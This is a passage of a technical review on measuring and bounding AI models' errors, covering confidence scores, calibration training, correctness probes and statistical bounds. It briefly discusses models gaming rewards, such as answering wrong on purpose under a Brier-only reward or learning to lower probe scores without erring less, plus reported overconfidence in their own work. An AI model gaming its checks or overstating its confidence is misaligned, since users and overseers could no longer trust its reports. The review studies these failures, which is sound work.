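For the October manuscripts, prediction-powered inference could combine an AI judge's verdict on every unformalised paper with expert readings of a few dozen. The existing expert verdicts wouldn't be suitable, because mathematicians chose which papers to read and nobody knows how likely any given paper was to be chosen. The result would also be an average over the whole group. Turning it into a statement about one manuscript requires an error score that separates the doubtful papers from the solid ones.

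## Estimating error from what the model says and does

A user can get an error score for a single output from the model that produced it, without extra training or access to the model's internal workings. The user can read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, ask how confident it is, run it several times and compare the answers, or have it review the finished work. The most important property of a raw score is its discrimination, or how well it separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, because a calibration set can correct the score's level later.

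### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) explains that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model writes the beam's sag as "13", "." and "9" with probabilities 0.98, 1.00 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.93. Getting these probabilities takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. But the provider has to release them, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial services often don't.

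The product of the token probabilities depends on wording and length as well as on certainty. "1.39 cm" and "13.9 mm" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them, so an answer with many possible phrasings looks less certain than it is. A derivation of 2,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of about two in a billion. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean per token, which is 0.99 here, but one very doubtful token barely changes it. If a plus or minus sign that determines the answer had a probability of only 0.01, the mean would fall from 0.990 to 0.988.

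A larger problem is that a token probability measures how likely the token is to come next in the text. A model that reasons at length has usually worked out "13.9" before it writes its final answer, so the final tokens can have probabilities near 1 even if the model used the wrong formula. Research from 2022 found that token probabilities were well calibrated on some multiple-choice tests, but they may be less reliable for recent reasoning models (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026).

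Poelitz and colleagues studied a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it. The system's token probabilities averaged 0.97, but only 53% of its choices were right. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of outputs with similar confidence, was 0.44. Asking the system for a probability for each candidate piece instead gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65.

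Some newer models, called typed decision models, avoid the wording problem by taking a list of options and returning one probability for each. In Brom's tests of two such systems, Laya and Jev, confidence had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96. These models suit choices from a short list, such as which department should handle a message, rather than outputs such as proofs or patches.

### Stated confidence

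Asking the model for a probability takes a few dozen tokens and works with any model that accepts text. The question should include the definition of an error, such as the one the engineering firm wrote down. Numbers are easier to use than words such as "probably", because such a word doesn't correspond to a known frequency until someone measures how often outputs labeled with it are right.

The tone of an ordinary answer is not a reliable guide to whether it is correct. In an experiment by Poelitz and colleagues with 210 participants, those who saw only the AI system's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not distinguish them from the right ones.

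Stated confidence tends to reflect difficulties that are visible in the question but may not reflect others. In the puzzle task, vaguer descriptions increased both errors and stated uncertainty. But when similar-looking pieces were available, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and stated uncertainty barely changed. By analogy, a model might lower its confidence if an engineer forgot to give the grade of steel, but not if two similar formulas exist and only one fits the supports.

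*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration. A likely reason is that many rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right, so accurately stating uncertainty earns no extra reward.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Most models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If ten runs give ten different values for a beam's sag, at least nine of them are wrong. If all ten agree, the answer is more likely to be right. This method doesn't require token probabilities, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one. That is practical for a beam calculation but much less so for something like OpenAI's 88-hour attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem.

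Counting identical texts would exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose ten runs return "13.9 mm" four times, "1.39 cm" twice, "0.0139 m" twice and "2.8 mm" twice. There are four different texts but only two different answers. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The method places two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge, and then measures the spread over the groups:

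H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. H is 0 if every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the answers scatter. For the ten runs, the entropy over texts is 1.92 bits. Over meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.72 bits. (The original version can also weight answers by their token probabilities.) The grouping adds to the cost, since ten answers can need up to 45 pairwise comparisons.

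Technical outputs can be hard to group. Two patches may look completely different but behave identically, so it is better to group patches by running them on the same inputs and comparing the results. Every attempted proof of a given theorem ends with the same conclusion, so grouping proofs by conclusion would give an entropy of 0 even if each one contained a different mistake.

The main weakness of repeated sampling is that it misses errors the model makes every time. Suppose the model misreads the beam's supports and treats both ends as clamped in every run. Clamping reduces the sag to a fifth, so each run returns 2.8 mm. All ten wrong answers agree, so the semantic entropy is 0.

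More samples don't help. Imagine 100 calculations of three kinds:

- On 80 of them, the model is right every time.
- On 12, each run has a 60% chance of being right, and the wrong answers scatter.
- On 8, the model makes the same mistake every time.

With one run per calculation, 12.8% of the answers are wrong on average. If the firm runs each calculation five times and accepts only unanimous answers, it accepts about 89 calculations, and 9.0% of those are wrong. With 50 runs it accepts 88, and 9.1% are wrong. Repeated sampling removes the unstable errors, but more runs would not remove the 8 errors that recur every time.

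Changing the question between runs catches some of these errors. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, includes a method called a prompt ensemble, which averages confidence over the original question and ten paraphrases. A paraphrase that describes the supports more plainly could expose the misreading, and so could a request to solve the problem by another method. But if the model has learned a wrong material constant, it will probably use that constant in every version.

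### A second pass

A reviewer can be the same model, given the output in a fresh conversation. *Adapt or Calibrate?* describes two light forms of this review. P(True) uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being correct, which requires access to token probabilities. In self-probing, the model gives a rating from 0 to 100, so the method needs only text. In a heavier form, the reviewer can search files and trace the consequences of a change before giving a number. This can take as much work as a small task.

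A model reviewing its own work can catch slips, such as a dropped sign, that it wouldn't repeat. It is much less likely to catch an error caused by a misconception, because it still has the misconception when it reviews. It can also accept work that merely looks competent.

### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed test of such reviews on technical work. It used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success.

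The estimating agent worked under one of four conditions. In the first, it saw the task description before the work began and could read the existing code. In the second, it saw the steps so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the work. In the third, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number. The agents had read-only access, so they couldn't run the tests.

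| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate at 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
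| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Brackets contain 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them. All three models were far too confident about finished patches. Flawed tests could explain part of the gap between the models' estimates and their success rates, but probably not all of it. Even if a third of the failed patches had been correct, the success rates would have been 57%, 48% and 51%, still below the estimates.

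Discrimination was also poor. An ordinary review of the finished patch had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, and both published intervals include 0.5, the chance level. Yona and colleagues found that 0.70 to 0.85 was typical for factual questions. A reviewer that can write and run its own tests would probably do better.

For every model, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the agent had seen less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, the agent put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because the model might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. None of the differences in ranking is statistically significant, though, and *Beyond Calibration* found the opposite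 on mathematics problems. Which estimate ranks tasks better may depend on how easily a model can verify its own finished work.

Confidence usually fell as the work went on, in both successful and failed runs. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, and the drop was slightly larger on tasks it went on to solve. Stopping every run with falling confidence would have ended nearly all of Claude's runs, including the successful ones.

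### Why recalibration beat the bug-finding prompt for GPT

The bug-finding prompt improved calibration for all three models, lowering ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one task, a patch that failed had added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the result and gave it 25%.

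ECE can fall because the model judges individual patches better or because it lowers all its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing how far the estimates fell on passing and failing patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on the passing patches and 12 on the failing ones. The prompt had lowered the reviewer's estimates overall without improving how it ranked the patches.

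Recalibration can make the same kind of shift by the right amount, without a new review. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's average estimate from 73% to 61%, which was still 26 points too high. Platt scaling fits a curve from stated to observed success on cases with known results, which moves the average estimate to match the observed success rate. It reached an ECE of 0.01 on GPT's ordinary reviews, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

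That ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, and it understates the error if the curve was fitted to the same 100 tasks. A forecaster who gave every GPT patch a 35% chance of success, GPT's overall rate, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.23. The best of GPT's own estimates from before or after the work had a worse Brier score, 0.31. For the other two models too, the overall success rate would have had a better Brier score than any estimate made before or after the work.

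For Gemini and Claude, the bug-finding prompt may have improved the ranking of patches, which recalibration can't do. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. AUROC rose for both, but with only 22 and 27 successes, neither increase is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). A firm should therefore test the prompt on its own cases before paying double for it. It makes sense to recalibrate the cheap review first and then check whether the expensive one improves the ranking.

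On a smaller set of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so a reviewer from another company would not have solved the problem. GPT favoured its own work, with an average confidence of 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's. Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%).

### Has overconfidence shrunk?

The models in that experiment are now old. The limited evidence on models released since mid-2026 suggests that some are close to calibrated on short-answer questions, while others are still far too confident. It also suggests that calibration remains a problem on hard technical work.

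The quality of models' stated confidence already varied before mid-2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including 50 that only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

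In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) compared two newer models by asking AI agents 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When the agents received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% and was right 89.4% of the time. When the evidence was buried among irrelevant files, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew to roughly 19 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Fable 5. Fable 5's stated confidence also gave some indication of which answers were right. With only the relevant documents, it was right on 95% of the answers where it stated at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of the 20 answers where its confidence was in the 80s.

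This is a small test by an author at a company that works on auditing AI outputs. The test's automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers as wrong because of their format, which makes models look more overconfident than they are. Still, about 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 wrong answers would have to be grading mistakes to explain all of its apparent overconfidence. Sánchez makes no claim about programming or mathematics.

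RadLE 2.0, a radiology test of 200 cases, gives a less direct comparison. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". Confident correct answers earn the most points, and confident wrong ones lose as many. Claude Fable 5 scored 758 out of 2,000, the best of 16 models, compared with 988.7 for radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The score mixes accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't isolate calibration. But Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy without having the highest score, and the researchers say several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often.

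Models have also improved on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, the best score was 33 when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were current. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 54. The score also rises when a model knows more facts, so the improvement is weak evidence of better self-assessment.

The result most relevant to technical work is much worse. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which predicts about 54 solutions, but it solved 9 (10.3%).

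Its estimates still had an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with an estimate of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Because there were only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.91. The successes also weren't independent, because some of the conjectures were linked and were solved by the same argument.

The 51-point gap overstates how wrong the model would be about a typical problem. The model chose the conjectures itself, and choosing those with the highest estimates also selects the ones it most overestimated. The estimates were also forecasts of whether it would find a solution, made before it tried. For 75 of the original 100 conjectures, it made partial progress but claimed no solution. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often finished proofs are wrong, which a mathematician who receives one needs to know.

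A newer model can also be better calibrated than an older one simply because it succeeds more often. A model that always states 95% confidence is overconfident by 60 points on tasks where it succeeds 35% of the time, but by only 5 points once it succeeds 90% of the time, even though its stated confidence is no more informative than before. Higher accuracy alone can't explain the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, because their accuracies were only 6.5 points apart on the same documents. For coding, the clearest test would be to repeat the February experiment with current models on tasks hard enough that they still fail often.

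## Training models and probes to predict errors

The error scores described so far use the model without further training. A developer who has many outputs with known ground truth can also train for a better score. One way is to train the model to output a probability that its answer is right. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) as input and predicts whether the output is wrong.

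### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that received a high reward more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a beam problem correctly, guessing gets a reward of 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward whenever the model has any chance of being right. If the model also states its confidence, the reward is the same whether it says 20% or 99%.

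*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, during training on mathematics. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the ECE restricted to bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The training reward did not encourage keeping any probability on alternative answers, even for problems the model often got wrong.

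### A reward for stating the true probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if, on average, nobody can do better than by stating the true probability. The Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

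p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. Other penalties that look just as sensible can lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so the model would learn to overstate its confidence.

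Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier penalty to the ordinary reward and called the method RLCR. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

A model that states its true probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This grows with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state that probability.

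RLCR needs both the correctness reward and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would receive a penalty of 0.25. With both terms, the deliberate failure earns 0 and the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, and combining it with the correctness reward makes deliberate failure attractive again, because the honest attempt would then earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

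*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a reward that puts weight α on correctness and 1 − α on calibration, and shows that stating the true probability is optimal for every α below 1. But the choice of α still matters, because with α = 0.3, an answer that is certain to be wrong and is labeled as such earns 0.70, while an attempt with an honestly stated 50% chance of success earns only 0.675 on average. The guide also stresses that such a reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, so developers still have to check calibration on held-out data.

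### Results with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Ordinary training produced an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but most of that improvement came from matching average confidence to overall accuracy, since stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.24.

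The RLCR reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty did. When the ordinarily trained model had to do this analysis before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

On six datasets unlike the training questions, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training or the original model's 0.40. But an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a bound. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A user can check for this without ground truth. If a model gives 70% confidence to a sag of 13.9 mm in one run and 60% to 2.8 mm in another, at least one of those percentages is too high.

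Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, later found a larger loss of accuracy. They trained three models on mathematics, and RLCR's accuracy was 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points below that of ordinary training. Ma and colleagues offer an explanation. If a model's confident responses are right more often than its hesitant ones, making right responses more likely also makes confident ones more likely. If the model is already overconfident, each update that improves accuracy then worsens calibration. This is compatible with the p² result, which describes the best possible model, not how training approaches it.

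Their remedy is to reward the two parts of a response separately. The solution tokens receive a reward for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence receive a calibration reward. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training, with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the model before training. Part of the calibration reward uses the average success over a group of attempts at the same problem, which is less noisy than a single verdict. But every attempt in the group shares that average, so if five of eight attempts succeed, it pulls the stated confidence of all eight towards 63%, including the three that failed.

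Lee and Lee instead have the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. They penalise right answers when the two differ, and penalise wrong answers more when confidence in the reasoning is high. With Qwen3-8B, this gave an ECE of 0.17 on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 0.22 for RLCR. All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current frontier systems.

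### Building a probe

A firm can only build a probe if it has access to the activations, which usually means running an open-weight model itself. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b come from fitting and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

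The firm needs the activations and the verdict for each archived calculation, including plenty of wrong ones. It has 500 cases, far fewer than the probe's thousands of weights. A probe with more weights than cases can usually fit any verdicts perfectly, even random ones, so the fitting procedure has to penalise large weights. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used 7,227 trivia questions and a strong penalty of this kind.

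The token just after the answer is a natural place to read the model's activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, at most layers, probes on activations from after the solution had lower calibration errors than probes on activations from before it. To choose a layer, the firm can fit one probe per layer and compare them on a validation set.

The final test needs a third set of cases, separate from those used to fit the probes and to choose among them. Suppose a firm fitted 60 worthless probes and picked the best using 150 right and 150 wrong calculations. If the probes were independent, the best one would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on those cases by luck alone. Calculations from the same project should also stay in the same set, because near-copies in different sets make the test too easy.

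A probe might only learn that long answers about buckling tend to be wrong. To check for such shortcuts, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* trained a classifier on word frequencies and text lengths alone. Its AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.59, so these features carried little information. If a similar control did as well as the firm's probe, the activations would add nothing. The firm also shouldn't reward the model for low probe scores during training, because it may learn to lower them without making fewer errors.

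### Do probes beat stated confidence?

Probes usually predict errors better than the stated confidence of a model that has not been trained to state it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found this in all three domains it tested, using the best layer for each probe. The comparison is less favourable to probes when the model has been trained with a calibration reward.

The table gives AUROCs first on the subject used for training, then on other subjects. The 2025 results come from Damani and colleagues and the 2026 results from Lee and Lee. The separate classifier is a trained model that judges another model's answers.

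| Model and training subject | Stated, ordinary training | Stated, RLCR | Separate classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-paragraph questions (2025) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (2025) | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (2026) | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.51 | not tested |
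| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (2026) | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.57 | not tested |

In mathematics, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR every time, but it fell close to chance on other subjects. A firm that consistently does one kind of work should probably try a separate classifier first, even though that means running a second model. The linear probe did worse than both, but it used only the last layer, which may not be the best one.

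Other research on probes mostly finds the same weakness. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that correctness probes don't transfer reliably between markedly different tasks, and that combining several probes didn't solve the problem. One exception is *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tested probes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that those trained on simple factual statements generally beat those trained on MMLU itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles these results by proposing that a model has some internal signals of truth that are general and others that are specific to a domain. A probe trained on one domain can learn a domain-specific signal, while training on several domains together can recover a general one. Earlier work reviewed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*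 (2026) fits this account, since probes transferred better after training on more than 40 varied datasets.

A probe can also run on the question alone, before the model writes anything. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used such probes to predict the answer a model would reach after reasoning. On average, the probes' confidence was high enough for their predictions to be used in 37% of test cases. However, predicting a model's answer is a different task from predicting whether that answer is right.

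### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns from this kind of training. They gave ten small open-weight models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, to answer directly without written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was

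1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. If a model puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

The researchers then trained a modified copy of each model, with a linear probe on its last layer, to predict the original's accuracy before it answered. They tested the copies on topics left out of the training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterwards, the probe's correlation was 0.73. (Part of the improvement could come from switching from a stated number to a probe.)

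On science and medicine, however, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the left-out medical topics, it correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model reliably chose the same wrong option, the predicted accuracy was often far too high. The prediction never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the true accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

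Arithmetic gave the opposite result, as confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The left-out topic was multiplication by a single digit, and the training questions included harder multiplications, so the test was close to the training data. On science or medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more confidence tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

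The models learned to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. The probe still tracked consistency there, so it wasn't simply copying the answer probabilities available at the last layer, but the closer tracking of accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

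A model can assess its consistency on any question, but its accuracy tracking works more like the firm's archive, as a record of past success on similar cases. This matters most for errors a model makes confidently. If the model treats both ends of every beam as clamped, a probe trained on other kinds of work will probably give those answers high confidence, because the model makes the error consistently, which is also why repeated sampling misses it. To catch the mistake, the probe would need training data that includes similar calculations with the same mistake, marked wrong. A firm that can label only a few more cases should therefore favour its own kind of work, especially answers the model gave confidently.

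These models were small and gave their estimates before answering, without reasoning. A model that has written out a derivation can check it for contradictions, so it may detect some errors that these models could not. But Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reached a related conclusion about ordinary stated confidence, using an experiment in which models could withhold an answer.

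### How a model computes its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how a model produces the confidence number it states, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The model forms a confidence signal at the token just after its answer, before it has to state a number, and later layers carry the signal to the position where it does. When the researchers replaced the activations at that token in a high-confidence case with those from a low-confidence case, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

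The signal contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations just after the answer explained 38%. Yet the stated confidence was no better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The researchers found a similar mechanism in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the signal was also spread over the reasoning.

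Research that locates a confidence signal within a network can help developers decide where to place a probe, and it could show when something other than the answer has changed a stated confidence. Knowing the signal's location doesn't provide an error rate or a bound on a single output, so developers still need a calibration set.

### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

Some researchers instead try to prove how accurate a model is by analysing its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

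The researchers found that the models give much more weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. A proof can check each part of this mechanism separately and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. One such proof guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average across the models, with about 4 million times fewer operations than trying every input. A proof that used 16 times fewer operations than that one guaranteed only 70.2%, and some others guaranteed almost nothing.

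The unexplained parts have small effects in practice, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. These worst cases accumulate across components, so the problem gets harder as models grow. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the formal approach to a type of layer that earlier analyses had left unexplained, again in very small models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that researchers have to construct a proof by hand for each model and task. The paper outlines how they could, in principle, build one from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features.

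Even a proof for a large model would only bound its average accuracy over a specified population of inputs, so the model could still fail on a particular input. The proof would also require a formal definition of the right answer to every input, which is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers. To define the right answers for beam calculations, the firm would have to write the rules of its structural program into the theorem, and it could then run that program on the case it cares about.

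## Turning an error score into a bound

The engineering firm can use its 500 archived calculations to correct the stated probabilities, set a threshold for accepting outputs, or put an interval around a number.

### Recalibrating a probability

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve from the score to the probability of being right. For a stated confidence q, let z = ln(q / (1 − q)). The recalibrated probability is

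p = σ(a·z + b),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, as in the linear probe. The firm chooses the a and b that make the archived verdicts most probable. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, for example, a stated 99% becomes 88%, 90% becomes 69% and 60% becomes 48%.

Temperature scaling divides z by a single parameter, the temperature T. This is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. With T = 2, a stated 90% becomes 75%. A stated 50% stays at 50% for any T, so the method can't repair a model that is right only 30% of the time when it states 50%.

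Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that the probability of being right never falls as the confidence rises. Suppose the archive has 50 calculations at each of four confidence levels, and 48% were right at 0.6, 62% at 0.7, 58% at 0.8 and 82% at 0.9. The dip from 62% to 58% breaks the assumption, so the method merges those two levels and assigns 60% to both. The resulting step function can follow a rising curve of any shape.

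Platt and temperature scaling can work with a few hundred cases because they estimate only one or two numbers. Isotonic regression needs more because it estimates every step separately. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that Platt scaling did better on small calibration sets, while isotonic regression was as good or better from about 1,000 cases. The number of wrong outputs matters as much as the total. If only 10 of the firm's 500 calculations were wrong, the slope of the curve depends mostly on those 10.

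*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) objects that these methods need access to the model's probabilities and can't handle open-ended answers, which is true of their classic forms. But Platt scaling accepts any number as input, including a confidence that the model states in words, and a long derivation can still be marked right or wrong.

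More seriously, none of the three methods gives a guarantee by itself, because the fitted curve is only an estimate. If the 20 calculations with the highest confidence scores in the archive were all correct, isotonic regression gives the next one like them a 100% chance of being correct. But 20 correct answers in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 14%.

### The exact bound for a fixed threshold

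The 14% comes from a calculation that needs no fitted curve. The firm fixes a threshold before it looks at any verdicts and accepts every output whose error score is below it. Each archived output is then either rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Let R be the unknown error rate among accepted outputs. If n archived outputs are accepted and the cases are independent, the number of wrong ones among them follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability R. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves this from the three categories.

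Suppose that none of the n accepted outputs is wrong. The chance of this is (1 − R)ⁿ, which falls as R grows. The 95% upper bound u is the error rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 299, the bound is just under 1%. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) traces the 3/n approximation to papers from 1934 and 1983 and notes that it applies only to a fixed acceptance rule and one model configuration.

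With k errors among the n accepted outputs, u is the rate at which a sample would have k errors or fewer with probability 5%:

Σ (n choose i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

Three errors in 300 give an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2.6%. The table shows how many accepted outputs the firm must check to support a given limit.

| Limit at 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Three errors |
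|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 |

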